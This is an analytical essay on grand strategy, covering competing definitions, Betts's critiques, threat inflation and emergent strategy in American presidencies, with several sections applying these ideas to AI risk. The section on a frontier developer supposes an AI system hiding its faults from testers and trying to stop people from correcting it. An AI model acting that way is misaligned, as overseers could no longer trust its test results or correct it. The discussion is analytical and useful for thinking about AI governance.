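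Kennedy, by contrast, wrote of policies that should operate "for decades, or even centuries". Milevski thinks that a strategy on this scale starts to determine policy instead of serving it. Labels such as primacy and neo-isolationism describe how a state behaves towards the world but don't name a goal, so debates about them become arguments about ideology. He contrasts them with containment, which in his view had one specific end, the collapse of the Soviet Union, and lasted because the Soviet Union did. This oversimplifies containment, since Kennan would also have accepted a Soviet system that mellowed.

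Even so, a wartime-only definition is much too narrow. Earle thought the best grand strategy might make war unnecessary, but under this definition that would not count as a success of grand strategy. The definition would also exclude the years before a war, when governments build most of what they fight with. Fuller even called wartime the grand strategist's resting time. Milevski's point about the instruments is a good reason to analyse war and peace separately, but both can still belong to one subject.

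### Who can have a grand strategy

Some scholars, including the military historian Williamson Murray, hold that only great powers can have a grand strategy, because weaker states spend their time reacting to stronger ones and have little room for long-term plans. Posen's Swiss example counts against this. Switzerland was not a great power, but its planners had an unusually clear theory of how to keep an invader away.

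Dombrowski and Reich, in *Across Type, Time and Space*, include more actors because they want to compare grand strategies and find out what causes them, and a handful of great powers provides too few cases. They ask the same six questions about each case, on matters such as its scope, its assumptions, its ends, ways and means, and how it balances threats against opportunities. To qualify, a state must be able to formulate goals, make independent decisions and command the means to carry them out. They exclude Libya, Somalia and Yemen for lack of capacity, and Belarus because it relies on Russia.

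Dombrowski and Reich also reject the idea that a grand strategy has to control the international system. A state can instead adapt to the system or detach from it. North Korea has remained largely detached for seven decades and has still shaped its region. Large states adapt too. Dombrowski and Reich found that China had done the most to shape events in the Indo-Pacific, while India and the United States adjusted. Pant and Kashyap agree that small states can have a grand strategy, and think scarcity makes one more necessary for them, although their strategies will usually be regional and reactive. The case for including small states seems strong, because those who exclude them confuse having a grand strategy with having a large effect on the world.

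Whether actors other than states can have a grand strategy is harder to judge. Hoffman favours a definition by the British-American strategist Colin Gray, which refers to "any or all the assets of a security community" and so doesn't require a state. Dombrowski and Reich include the European Union, the Taliban and the Islamic State group. These are relatively easy cases, because the two armed movements fought wars and ruled territory, and the European Union does much of what a government does. An international organisation with its own budget and authority might pass their test, but one that needs every member's consent for each step would probably not be independent enough. Some writers on long-term risk treat humanity as a whole as an actor, but nobody makes decisions for it.

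Nichols and Preston widen the concept further than Dombrowski and Reich do. Their volume, *Rethinking American Grand Strategy*, has a chapter on social movements and another on the Black American thinker W. E. B. Du Bois, who used Woodrow Wilson's language of self-determination to challenge American claims to be promoting democracy. Du Bois could have had a grand principle, in Silove's terms. But he had few of the instruments a grand plan would need, so he falls short on means by Dombrowski and Reich's test.

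### Whether there has to be an adversary

Randall (2015) argues in *Strategy and the role of the enemy* that "without an enemy there can be no strategy". In his view, if nobody opposes an aim, a government can pursue it as policy. He accepts that disease and bad weather also ruin plans, difficulties that soldiers call friction, but argues that the enemy is the only source of friction that tries to make matters worse. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, for example, its aircraft flew high to avoid losses. Yugoslav forces took advantage of this by setting out dummy targets, and NATO used expensive weapons on them.

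Bakich makes the same distinction when he writes that strategy "is not a game against nature where rules are fixed". Engineers can reuse a flood barrier design that works, but a general who repeats a successful manoeuvre may find that the enemy has prepared for it.

Dombrowski and Reich disagree with Randall. They hold that grand strategy can address three kinds of threat: kinetic ones, which involve armed force; anthropogenic ones, such as climate change; and naturogenic ones, such as viruses. They note that COVID-19 killed more Americans than the Korean and Vietnam wars combined, and that the government responded with emergency measures, including the use of the military. For climate change, they cite a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 deaths a year and call it conservative. These numbers show that a hazard may deserve as much money and attention as a war, but Randall could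 accept them and still call the response policy rather than grand strategy.

Peter Layton offers a better answer in The Strategy Bridge's *Defining Grand Strategy*. He defines strategy by its interaction with "intelligent and adaptive others", who may be friends, neutrals or adversaries. The hazard doesn't have to be one of them, as the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 shows. Nichols and Preston report that American military leaders at first dismissed the disease to their allies as a "three-day fever", and that the warring countries restricted newspaper coverage of it more than neutral Spain did. Health officials knew that closing schools and banning gatherings would slow the spread, but wartime pressure in the United States and Britain stood in the way. About 675,000 Americans died, roughly six times as many as died in the war. The virus had no intentions, but anyone who wanted to stop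 it needed a strategy for dealing with generals, allied governments and editors, all of whom had other aims.

On Layton's test, then, a disease can be the object of a strategy as long as the response depends on other people's choices. But most public policy also depends on other people's choices. A tax authority, for example, deals with intelligent and adaptive others every day. Anyone who adopts Layton's test therefore needs some other way to keep grand strategy from covering all of government.

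### Miller's objections and the case for a wide subject

In *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane*, Paul Miller criticises the widest definitions, in which grand strategy coordinates all of a nation's resources to achieve its ultimate goals. He argues that such coordination is unachievable, and that these definitions overstate the importance of strategy as a master concept, could unintentionally militarise domestic policy, and blur the line between strategy and policy.

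Coordination on that scale would fail because, outside a total war, few governments can tell their citizens what to invest in or research. The literature on epidemics supports the worry about militarisation. Once hospitals count as instruments of national security, officials have a reason to judge them by what they add to national power. Dombrowski and Reich treat American talk of a "war" on COVID-19 as one sign that epidemics belong in grand strategy. Nichols and Preston also want public health included, but they trace such language to wartime antagonisms, and their account of 1918 shows that military priorities made the epidemic worse.

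Miller's remedy is to limit grand strategy to planning across a whole government rather than a whole nation. He would keep the ultimate political aims in the definition, because he doubts that anything else would separate grand strategy from strategy. Milevski replies that Miller himself identifies two other differences, the range of instruments and the role in peacetime. But the Air Force glossary that Milevski quotes already included both in its definition of ordinary strategy, so Miller's doubt seems justified.

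Nichols and Preston answer critics of a wide concept by arguing that it is more realistic. They say a theory that leaves out race, gender, the environment and public health "can only be so useful", because these matters affect peace and security whether or not strategists study them. Since a state's security also often depends on people outside government, contributors to their volume examine immigration, religion and the adoption of children across borders. The editors treat grand strategy as a way of organising knowledge about international history around methods, means and desired ends. Some contributors, however, question the need to widen the subject, and others doubt that the concept is legitimate at all.

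Recordati also values this variety, and suggests that it may help the concept survive and grow. He quotes the opposite view from the French strategist Hervé Coutau-Bégarie, who complained that "everything became strategic, and strategy was nowhere to be found". Which of them is right depends on what the concept is for. Looking too widely may lead a historian to write a shapeless book, but it leaves an official with a fixed budget no basis for refusing anything.

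A wide concept of grand strategy easily covers AI risk, since software engineering, company rules, export controls and treaties would all count as means. But it may exclude nothing, and then no evidence could show that a government lacks a grand strategy or that its strategy has failed. A narrow concept supports testable claims, such as that a particular deployment of forces would deter an attack on a data centre, but it omits most of what matters, including alignment research and the decisions of private developers.

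A reasonable compromise is to let the concept cover a wide range of actors and means but set strict requirements for ends. An actor would have a grand strategy for AI only if it had chosen a few ends, ranked them, and could explain how each instrument was meant to serve them. The ranking requirement would be the main limit on what counts. Critics could then check whether the actor gave up lesser aims when they conflicted with greater ones.

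### A frontier developer and an accident-prone technology

Suppose a frontier developer makes plans years ahead about research, computing power and the release of its models. Art's definition excludes the company because it has no armed forces, and Luttwak's excludes it because it operates in peacetime. Kennedy's would cover the company's instruments, which include money, technical knowledge and influence over governments, but it requires the actor to be a nation. A definition limited to security goals would include the company's work against misuse but not its commercial growth, unless its managers argued that growth pays for the safety work.

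By Dombrowski and Reich's test, the company can set goals and has the means to pursue them, but it is only partly independent, because a government can restrict what it sells or cut off its supply of chips. Its competitors and regulators adapt to what it does, which meets Layton's condition, and a competitor with incompatible aims might meet Randall's. Miller's remedy works badly here because planning across the whole of a government would leave out the organisations that build the models and decide how to test them.

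An AI system may cause harm because its makers misjudged what it had learned. Testing, inspection and legal liability may help against such a defect, but military force is of little use. Defense Priorities counts protecting the population among a state's vital interests, so even a narrow definition covers the goal of preventing this harm. That definition still excludes the case because the remedy doesn't require military power. Wartime definitions exclude it as well. The system would be the object of a strategy, and the actors would be the developers and governments responsible for it.

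The defect has no intentions, so Randall would call it a problem for engineers and policymakers. He would be right if a single developer controlled the technology and could test it for as long as necessary. When several developers compete, how long each can spend testing depends on what it expects the others to do, so the problem becomes strategic in Layton's sense.

In a loss of control, an AI system that hid its faults from testers or tried to stop people from correcting it would meet Randall's description of an enemy, as a source of friction that tries to make matters worse. A test that worked once might then fail the next time, because the system could have learned what the testers were looking for. Developers therefore have to plan without being sure whether their next model will be a hazard or an adversary.

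## The case that grand strategy is an illusion

Anyone who recommends a grand strategy assumes that an actor with well-chosen ends and suitable means could make one work. Richard Betts, an American political scientist who worked for the National Security Council in the 1970s, examined that assumption for military force in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000). The article defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends", sets out ten critiques of its practicability, and replies to each. The question is partly moral, because a government has no excuse for killing people if it cannot expect force to achieve anything.

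Other political scientists later extended the doubt to grand strategy as a whole. Some cite Betts in support, although he did not conclude that strategy was impossible.

### What has to go right

For Betts, a strategy works when four things happen. Leaders devise a rational scheme for reaching a political aim through fighting or the threat of it, and their forces carry the scheme out. It keeps working when the enemy reacts, and the result comes close to the aim. The sceptic's argument then runs as follows:

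1. Using force makes sense only if leaders can reasonably expect all of this to happen.
2. Leaders cannot tell good gambles from bad ones in advance, and the results of past gambles teach them little.
3. Hidden motives, limited attention and cultural misunderstanding distort their choices.
4. Armies and ministries do something other than what leaders chose, and the fighting changes what leaders want.
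5. Democratic politics makes policy inconsistent and produces compromises that achieve nothing.
6. So leaders can seldom expect force to achieve what they intend.

The ten critiques support the second to fifth steps. None of them has to show that success is impossible, because several modest doubts can together make it unlikely. If each of Betts's four conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 percent. This figure is too low if leaders can notice a failure and correct it.

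### Churchill's gamble

The first critique is that nobody can say in advance which risks are reasonable. Betts's example is Britain's decision to fight on in 1940. By late May the German army had broken through in France and British troops were retreating to Dunkirk. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to find out through Italy whether Hitler would accept terms that left Britain independent. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, persuaded his colleagues to reject the idea.

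Churchill's government did have a plan. The chiefs of staff thought that the air force and navy might prevent an invasion, and that blockade, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries might then defeat Germany, provided that the United States gave Britain full economic and financial support. Much of this was wrong. The German economy was not close to breaking, British bombers could do it little damage at the time, and no revolt overthrew German rule. Britain ended up on the winning side because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December. Churchill had hoped that the Americans would join the war, but he controlled neither of Hitler's decisions.

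Britain therefore achieved its aim, but largely in a way it had not planned. Most people now call the decision inspired, although a sensible minister could have called it reckless on the information available in May 1940.

The worse a negotiated peace would have been, the lower the chance of victory needed to justify fighting on. Suppose that victory counts as 100 and defeat after fighting on counts as 0. A minister who valued a settlement with Hitler at 20 should have fought on if the chance of victory was above 20 percent. If he thought a settlement would preserve the empire, and valued it at 60, the chance had to be above 60 percent. We can't tell from Britain's victory which valuation was right. Some historians have since argued that Britain should have explored terms, because the war used up much of its wealth and ended its time as a leading power.

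Betts also asks whether a strategist who takes a gamble with a 30 percent chance of success and wins is better than one who takes a gamble with a 40 percent chance and loses. If the stakes and the alternatives were the same, the loser made the better choice, but historians will usually praise the winner. A single result is weak evidence of the odds. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that a gamble had a 30 or a 40 percent chance of success. Learning that it succeeded should raise her confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 57 percent. She would need well over a hundred comparable gambles to tell the two rates apart reliably, and no state fights that many comparable wars.

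Betts replies that uncertainty about the odds does not make all gambles equal, and the same arithmetic supports him. If the historian thinks a strategy's chance of success is equally likely to be 5 percent or 70 percent, one success should raise her confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 93 percent. Strategists can often reject terrible options even though they can't rank nearly equal ones.

The second, more sweeping critique is that results rarely follow from plans. War has so many interacting parts that a small event can have very large effects, a property mathematicians call nonlinearity. Betts answers that if nobody could find and manipulate causes well enough to produce intended effects, analysts, politicians and generals "should all quit and go fishing". That describes what would follow if the critique were true, but doesn't show that it is false. A better answer is that events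 can be unpredictable in detail and still favour one side. Nobody could have forecast the battles of 1944, but the Allies' far larger supply of ships, aircraft and fuel made their victory likely. Besides, one side's success in war is usually the other's failure, so many strategies would fail even if everybody planned well.

### What minds do to a strategy

Leaders may not know why they want a war. A president who fights mainly because he is afraid of looking weak will give political reasons and may believe them, but nobody will have worked out how the fighting serves a political aim. Betts answers this third critique by arguing that a choice can be sound whatever the motive behind it. That seems right about the initial decision. Churchill may have relished defiance, but that doesn't determine whether Britain should have fought on. Hidden motives do more harm later, when the stated reasons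 no longer apply and the leader carries on anyway.

The fourth critique is that nobody can hold all the relevant facts in mind. Leaders simplify, rely on familiar historical comparisons, and avoid admitting when their aims conflict. Betts thinks this limits how complicated a strategy should be but doesn't prevent people from forming one.

The fifth concerns coercion, which works on an enemy's will and so requires the enemy to understand the message. From 1965 American leaders bombed North Vietnam in gradual steps, partly to signal resolve while leaving room for a settlement. Hanoi's leaders did not give in. They may have misread the signal, or understood it and been willing to endure the bombing. Betts replies that cultural blindness is a much stronger objection to subtle signalling than to brute force. An army can capture a port even if the enemy misunderstands the purpose of the attack.

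### What organisations and politics do to it

The sixth critique concerns friction. Thousands of people have to carry out what leaders choose, and delays and mishaps build up. By the time an order takes effect, the situation that prompted it may have passed. But the enemy suffers from friction too, and planners can allow for it. Walling (2015), in a review also called *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, explains that Betts wants plans with few parts because this leaves fewer chances for friction between them.

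The seventh critique, goal displacement, is harder to plan around. It happens when an organisation's standard procedures become ends in themselves. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to report high numbers whether or not the war was closer to ending. Leaders can correct this by checking whether a measure reflects real progress, but they can't check everything, and an army can't function without routines.

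According to the eighth critique, war changes the policy it is supposed to serve. During the First World War, governments that had lost hundreds of thousands of men found it hard to accept a modest peace, because it would not seem to justify the losses. Betts can reply that leaders should revise their aims as they learn how much they will lose in a war. It is a mistake to enlarge those aims to justify losses that nobody can recover.

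The last two critiques concern democratic politics. Elections and coalitions bring in people with different aims, so policy may change before a strategy has had time to work. The usual answer is that autocrats also make mistakes, and persist in them. Hitler, for example, attacked the Soviet Union with little organised opposition at home and nobody in a position to stop him.

Betts largely accepts the final critique, which is about compromise. In a budget dispute, both sides gain something if they split the difference. But if some ministers want to send an overwhelming force and others want to send none, the compromise may be a force large enough to take casualties and too small to win. Betts borrows an image from Clausewitz, who wrote that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway. Walling reports that Betts thought the Clinton administration had done this in Somalia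 and the Balkans. Betts advises leaders either to stay out or to commit enough force to win.

### How much of strategy Betts rescued

Walling thinks Betts showed that every critique is partial, but that together they led Betts to expect that whatever can go wrong with a strategy often will. The article's abstract calls the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy "weak at best". Betts therefore recommends that governments avoid war unless the stakes are extremely high and there is good evidence of a reasonable chance of success. He advises them not to fight preventive wars and, when they do go to war, to concentrate their forces and try to win quickly.

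Walling objects that this all-or-nothing advice does not suit medium-sized threats, which may call for an intermediate response such as special operations, even though these can turn into half-measures. Restraint is also an option only for an actor that can safely do nothing. Britain in 1940 was already at war, so it could not stay out, and negotiating would also have been a gamble.

Both critics and defenders of grand strategy cite Betts. David Edelstein and Ronald Krebs, two American political scientists, cite him for the view that strategy is an illusion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Strategic Planning for the Next President, Part One* quotes his conclusion that "effective strategy is not impossible", and that the only alternative is to give up force as an instrument of policy. The second reading is more accurate. But Betts was defending a narrow kind of strategy, in which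 a government uses armed force for a stated aim. Grand strategy involves more instruments and a longer period, so each of his critiques applies to it more strongly.

### Edelstein and Krebs against the ritual of strategy

"Delusions of Grand Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), by Edelstein and Krebs, attacks the formal strategy documents that American governments produce in peacetime. Edelstein and Krebs argue that strategising makes sense only if a state has consistent preferences, can compare the benefits and drawbacks of its options, and can follow through. They think no state meets these conditions, because adversaries deceive and their interests change, officials revise their beliefs to fit what they have already done, and departments fight over the strategy. In 2010 an independent panel found that the Pentagon's four-yearly defence reviews had come to justify decisions already taken.

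Edelstein and Krebs conceded that American foreign policy had been fairly steady since 1945, but credited this to the country's wealth, its business interests and its liberal political culture. They recommended pragmatism, by which they meant judging each problem separately, tolerating small failures and learning from them.

The National Interest's *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos* replies that the critics had mistaken a planning process for grand strategy. It describes grand strategy as a set of core ideas that improves improvisation, and compares it to jazz, in which the musicians share a key and adapt as they play. In Silove's terms, the critics were attacking grand plans while their opponents were defending grand principles. Both sides could be right, and the evidence from Project Solarium and the published security strategies suggests that plans are the weaker of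 the two.

The reply also challenges the claim that wealth and culture explain American policy. The United States was rich and liberal in 1919, yet it withdrew from Europe. After 1945 its leaders, having learned from that mistake, rebuilt western Europe and Japan and took on their defence. Joshua Busby, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, also cites scholarship showing that some leaders drew lessons from the Depression and the war. The comparison shows that wealth and liberal culture were not enough to produce the later policy, but not how much the leaders' ideas added, because a strong Soviet army stood in central Europe in 1945 and not in 1919.

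The National Interest is more convincing about weapons. A government may have to order ships or aircraft decades before it uses them, so it must have some idea of what it will want them for, which a purely case-by-case policy can't provide.

Debra Decker objects in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* that state governments and companies face the same difficulties and have long found planning useful. The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company sees its profits every quarter, while foreign policy, Edelstein and Krebs argue, has no clear measure of costs and benefits, even in retrospect.

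Several defenders add that the critics have a grand strategy of their own. Edelstein and Krebs want a more restrained foreign policy that avoids "peripheral interventions", which requires a view about which interests are central. This is fair, but it isn't a defense of formal reviews, which Edelstein and Krebs mainly criticized. And if every set of assumptions counts as a grand strategy, the claim that a country needs one is empty.

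### Threat inflation

Edelstein and Krebs also argued that strategising is dangerous because it encourages threat inflation, which means describing dangers as greater or more numerous than the evidence supports. They traced it to the incentives of the people who write strategies. Officials who have spent months on a review don't want to conclude that nothing needs to change. Departments can ask for more money if the world looks dangerous. An official who misses a real threat suffers more than one who warns of a threat that never appears, so reviewers concentrate on what could happen and neglect how likely it is. For example, in 1994, less than three years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Clinton administration acknowledged in its first strategy document that the communist threat was gone, but called the remaining dangers "more diverse".

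An exaggerated threat can become a real one through the security dilemma. Edelstein and Krebs cite the Obama administration's "pivot" to Asia. American officials described it as compatible with good relations with Beijing, but many in China saw it as the start of containment.

These incentives are real, but they don't show how often reviews exaggerate threats. Warning of unlikely dangers can be rational. If missing a threat would do a country fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, its officials ought to act on a chance of about 2 percent. The bias arises because a mistake has different consequences for the official than for the country. It is hard to detect afterwards, because when no attack comes, the preparations may have deterred it.

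Early Cold War history gives mixed support to the theory that strategic reviews inflate threats. Kennan thought the drafts of NSC-68 exaggerated Soviet ambitions, which fits the theory well. But Eisenhower's review three years later led to a policy meant to hold down the cost of defence, perhaps because he wanted to save money and made rival teams argue their cases in front of him. If so, a review does not have to inflate threats when the person who orders it wants something else.

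Busby sees a possible contradiction in Edelstein and Krebs's argument. If wealth and culture determine foreign policy, writing strategies can't do much harm, and if writing strategies can do harm, good ones should be able to help. Edelstein and Krebs could reply that these factors set the general direction of policy while strategy reviews influence particular decisions, such as whether to invade Iraq. But then a better review might have prevented the invasion, as defenders of strategy believe. The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a related point about George W. Bush, whose administration planned badly for Iraq in 2003 and much better from late 2006. If the same president can plan badly and then well, circumstances don't fix the quality of strategy.

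### Whether a complex world needs more strategy or less

In 2020 Krebs returned to the subject with Daniel Drezner and Randall Schweller in "The End of Grand Strategy", a *Foreign Affairs* article that accepts that grand strategy may have worked in the past. *Grand Strategy Is No Silver Bullet, But It Is Indispensable* (Ehrhardt and Ryan, 2020) reports their view that grand strategy "works best on predictable terrain", where leaders understand how power is distributed, citizens agree on national goals, and institutions are stable. They thought the United States had lost these conditions because power had spread among many kinds of actors, the parties were far apart, and voters distrusted experts. They proposed proceeding in small steps and giving more authority to regional commanders, envoys and specialists.

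Gavin and Steinberg, in *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map*, accept that the world is complex but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the more goals a government has, and the more those goals conflict, the more it needs a way to choose between them. For example, they ask how an officer could decide whether to support Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, when helping an ally would worsen a humanitarian disaster. The officer can learn from local knowledge what each choice would do, but not how much the alliance matters compared with the lives. They add that in a democracy, elected leaders should make that judgement. They also think small steps are unsuited to sudden changes such as the crisis of July 1914 or the revolutions of 1989.

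Drezner, Krebs and Schweller responded that these were arguments for wanting a grand strategy, and that Gavin and Steinberg had not explained how to overcome the obstacles to having one. They also drew the opposite lesson from the examples. They argued that grand strategies led the European powers into war in 1914 and led the United States to invade Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, and that more cautious steps might have prevented both disasters.

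Critics of grand strategy are right that needing one doesn't show that anyone can produce it. But the argument about delegation still holds, because it doesn't depend on foresight. Someone has to rank the goals before specialists can make consistent choices, and a ranking can be useful even if every forecast turns out wrong.

Both sides cite Franklin Roosevelt, nicknamed "the juggler", in support of their view. Drezner, Krebs and Schweller use the nickname as evidence that he improvised. The National Interest uses it too, but argues that he held to a few principles throughout, including defeating Germany first and relying on American wealth and technology more than on manpower. The two descriptions are compatible, because he improvised almost everything except the order of his priorities. His record therefore supports having a short list of principles but gives little support to detailed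 planning.

Ehrhardt and Ryan dispute the idea that the past was predictable. When Lord Lansdowne became British foreign secretary in 1900, rival navies were growing, the war in South Africa was going badly, and the cabinet was divided over basic principles. He nevertheless gave up Britain's traditional avoidance of alliances, made one with Japan, and settled old disputes with France and the United States. By the end of 1905, Britain's naval position was better than it had been for two decades. His success is good evidence against the claim that grand strategy needs calm conditions, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds in rough ones, since historians are more likely to write about ministers like Lansdowne than about those whose new policies failed.

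Ehrhardt and Ryan conclude that grand strategy is best seen as a habit of mind. Betts, who wrote the article "The Grandiosity of Grand Strategy" (2019) and the chapter *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?* (2021), had come to distrust this kind of defence. In Recordati's summary of his argument, defenders of grand strategy "rescue [it] by definition". When critics show that plans fail, the defenders redefine grand strategy as a flexible process, which failed plans can't discredit. Betts thinks the idea makes sense in the abstract but "falters in application". Interviewed by White in *What Makes Strategy Grand?* (2020), he says that leaders seldom know what a policy will cost and often guess. He also suggests that Nixon and Kissinger got results partly by bypassing the normal process of government, which he describes as a big risk.

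Recordati replies that the critics' case depends on defining grand strategy as a master plan, which many strategists and historians never had in mind. He is right about the history, and an adaptive process is a respectable thing to study. But Betts's complaint applies whenever someone recommends that process to a government, because the government will want to know whether it works. Defenders can answer by saying in advance what would count as failure, such as leaders repeatedly sacrificing the first goal in their declared ranking to the third. Unless they do, any result is compatible with grand strategy as a habit of mind. Ionut Popescu and Hal Brands have tested such claims in historical case studies.

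### The premises applied to a fast-moving technology

Betts wrote about war, and not all of his critiques apply to a technology such as AI. Gambles on AI are easier to judge in some respects. Wars are rare and their lessons come late, whereas engineers can run the same test thousands of times before a release and tell a 30 percent failure rate from a 40 percent one. This works only for failures small enough to repeat, and results for one generation of systems may not apply to the next. The risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once is harder to judge than Churchill's gamble was, because his advisers at least had earlier wars to reason from. Churchill could also have reopened the question of peace terms a month later, but a developer that publishes the full contents of a model can't take them back.

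The premise that opponents will defeat any scheme is weaker for AI risk than for war, at least until an AI system itself works against the people who test it. A rival company wants to sell more, not to wreck its competitor's safety plan, and it would benefit from avoiding an accident that discredited the whole industry. The premise is somewhat stronger between hostile states, where each may suspect the other of using safety talks to catch up.

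Limits on thinking are probably a bigger problem. A general can compare a campaign with hundreds of earlier ones, but someone planning for AI systems that do not yet exist has only loose analogies. Cultural misunderstanding matters a great deal for agreements between rivals, because each has to understand what the other has promised. It matters less for most work on AI risk, such as better testing, which doesn't require anyone to interpret a signal correctly.

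The speed of AI development makes friction much worse for governments. If a law takes three years to pass and the technology changes every few months, the law will regulate something that no longer exists. A company can change its own rules in a week. This difference favours laws that set the aims and leave the technical details to a body that can revise them quickly. Goal displacement is a danger for both governments and companies. Nobody can measure safety directly, so developers and regulators use test scores instead, and a team under pressure may learn to raise the scores without making the system any safer.

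Compromise does less harm when a measure can be partly carried out and still be useful. Half the proposed money for alignment research, for example, still funds some research. Other measures work only above a threshold. If only half the developers agree to stop work on a dangerous kind of system, the agreement may give the lead to the least careful developers. A legislator would need to know which kind of measure is being negotiated before accepting a compromise.

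Threat inflation also works differently with AI. Few people in a defence ministry benefit from saying that the enemy is weak, but many people in a profitable industry benefit from saying that its products are safe, so the threat could be understated as well as exaggerated. Exaggerating a rival's progress can be self-fulfilling, because it gives both sides a reason to hurry. Exaggerating the chance that a system is misaligned wastes money and delays benefits, but it doesn't make the system more dangerous the way fear can make a neighbour more hostile.

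Betts's remedy is the hardest to apply to AI. He advises governments that doubt their strategy to stay out of the war, which is possible for most wars. But a single company or country that stays out of AI development does not stop others from pursuing it, so it still faces the risk and has less influence over how they proceed. Restraint would work as Betts intends only if an agreement covered nearly all the capable developers, and reaching that agreement would require a strategy.

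## Planned and emergent strategy in historical cases

An emergent strategy is a consistent course of action that forms through adaptation and learning, without a prior plan. The idea comes from Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar who in the 1970s defined strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. That definition let him compare what an organisation had intended with what it did. He called a strategy deliberate when the pattern matched the intention, and emergent when nobody had intended the pattern. Two of his first case studies covered the car maker Volkswagen and American policy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973.

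The best-known business example is Honda's arrival in the United States. In 1959 the company sent a small team to Los Angeles, mainly to sell large motorcycles. These broke down because Americans rode them farther and faster than Japanese customers did. Meanwhile, shops began asking about the 50cc bikes that the staff rode on errands. Honda started selling those, and by the mid-1960s it had about half the American market. Consultants who studied the company in 1975 instead attributed its success to a deliberate strategy of making small motorcycles cheaply in huge numbers. Both accounts may be partly right, since shops could only order a bike that Honda already knew how to make well. Scholars of foreign policy have had a similar disagreement about presidents.

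Emergent strategy is narrower than Silove's grand behaviour because it requires learning. A legislature that keeps military bases open to preserve jobs shows a lasting pattern of behaviour without having learned anything.

### Goals, feedback and failure

In deliberate planning, leaders set goals, then choose the means and give orders. In emergent strategy, they start with a pressing problem and some broad preferences, try something, and repeat what works. They may settle on a long-term goal only after several such steps.

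A planner who gets bad news changes the means but keeps the goal, at least until the next review, while someone following an emergent strategy may conclude that the goal was wrong. A planner at Honda would have repaired the broken clutches and kept trying to sell large motorcycles.

Planners fail when they miss their goal, but leaders who expect to learn along the way can treat a failed first attempt as information. They fail when they repeat a mistake or notice it too late. This makes emergent strategy harder to judge, because leaders who never fixed a goal can claim that they wanted to end up wherever they did.

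Mintzberg thought that purely deliberate and purely emergent strategies were both rare. A purely deliberate strategy would need exact intentions, shared by everyone in the organisation and never disturbed by outside events, while a purely emergent one would need consistent action without intention. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to decide how much adjustment makes a planned strategy emergent.

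### Popescu on presidents who adapted

In *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2017), the political scientist Ionut Popescu applied Mintzberg's idea to American presidents. He contrasted it with what he called the grand strategy paradigm, the belief that a state succeeds abroad if it has the right grand strategy and carries it out. For each administration, he asked whether its strategy formed by design or by adaptation, and whether its foreign policy succeeded.

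In his 2018 review essay *Does Grand Strategy Matter?*, Alexander Kirss explains that Popescu chose as his cases critical moments at which an administration had significantly changed American strategy, for better or worse. That gave him every president from Truman onwards except Kennedy, Johnson, Ford and Carter. The rule suits a study of change, but it excludes any administration that did well by keeping to an existing course, as one with a good plan might. Omitting Johnson is also awkward, because his presidency may be the best American example of adaptation that ended badly. He took the United States into the Vietnam War in steps, several of them responses to the failure of the step before.

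Kirss reports that Popescu concludes presidents do better when they adapt than when they follow a design. The claim in the summary of Popescu's book is narrower, that learning produces better results than a long-term plan "in some cases". One of his examples is Bill Clinton. In an article on the lessons of Bosnia and Kosovo, Popescu describes how Clinton's administration began with a theory of sharing burdens with the United Nations and ended with a very different view of what a superpower had to do itself.

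Critics replied that learning in office is not enough. The National Interest's *Making Grand Strategy Grand Again* argues that a president who takes office without a guiding vision will drift and waste effort. Popescu later moved some way towards this view. When Drezner, Krebs and Schweller proposed in 2020 to do without grand strategy, he objected in The National Interest's *It's Too Soon For America To Kill Its Grand Strategy* that planning and adaptation work best together. He wrote that leaders need a long-term objective to check whether their actions are helping, because they rarely admit mistakes and political polarisation makes admitting them even harder. He also accepted that either approach can end badly. Containment contributed to both the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Vietnam War. George W. Bush's improvised campaign in Afghanistan overthrew the Taliban quickly, but the lack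 of long-term planning hurt American efforts for the next two decades.

His point about objectives is the most useful part of the argument. Leaders can use feedback to learn what happened, but they can't tell whether the outcome was good or bad without some idea of what they want.

### Brands on four administrations

Hal Brands studied the administrations of Truman, Nixon, Reagan and George W. Bush in *What Good Is Grand Strategy?* (2014). The Nixon chapter continues into Ford's presidency because Henry Kissinger directed foreign policy under both men. His earlier monograph, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Grand Strategy* (2012), covers the Truman and Kissinger years, which Brands chose as turning points in American policy. He judges an administration by how far it advanced its own most important aims and what it sacrificed to do so, and he doesn't use a numerical score.

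Brands judges the Truman administration favourably, but in his account it improvised a great deal. American officials launched the Marshall Plan in June 1947 to revive the economies of western Europe, expecting economic aid to be enough. But governments that joined had to take risks, such as removing communists from their cabinets and accepting West Germany's recovery, which increased tension with Moscow. After a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin in 1948, officials decided that Europeans would not rebuild unless they felt safe. The United States then joined its first peacetime military alliance, NATO, which had not been part of the original plan. Throughout, the goal was a balance of power in Europe and East Asia that favoured the United States.

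The same process also produced one of America's worst commitments, through steps that each followed sensibly from the one before. Officials wanted Japan to recover, and Japan needed markets and raw materials in Southeast Asia, so they became anxious to keep communists out of power in French Indochina. By the early 1950s, the United States was paying most of the costs of France's war there.

In Brands's view, Truman made his greatest blunder in Korea in the autumn of 1950. After General Douglas MacArthur's successful landing at Inchon, the United States was close to its limited aim of restoring the prewar situation. Truman instead let MacArthur try to unify the country by force, and in November China intervened. This too was adaptation, because the administration changed its goal in response to unexpected success, but it forgot that Korea mattered less to it than Europe.

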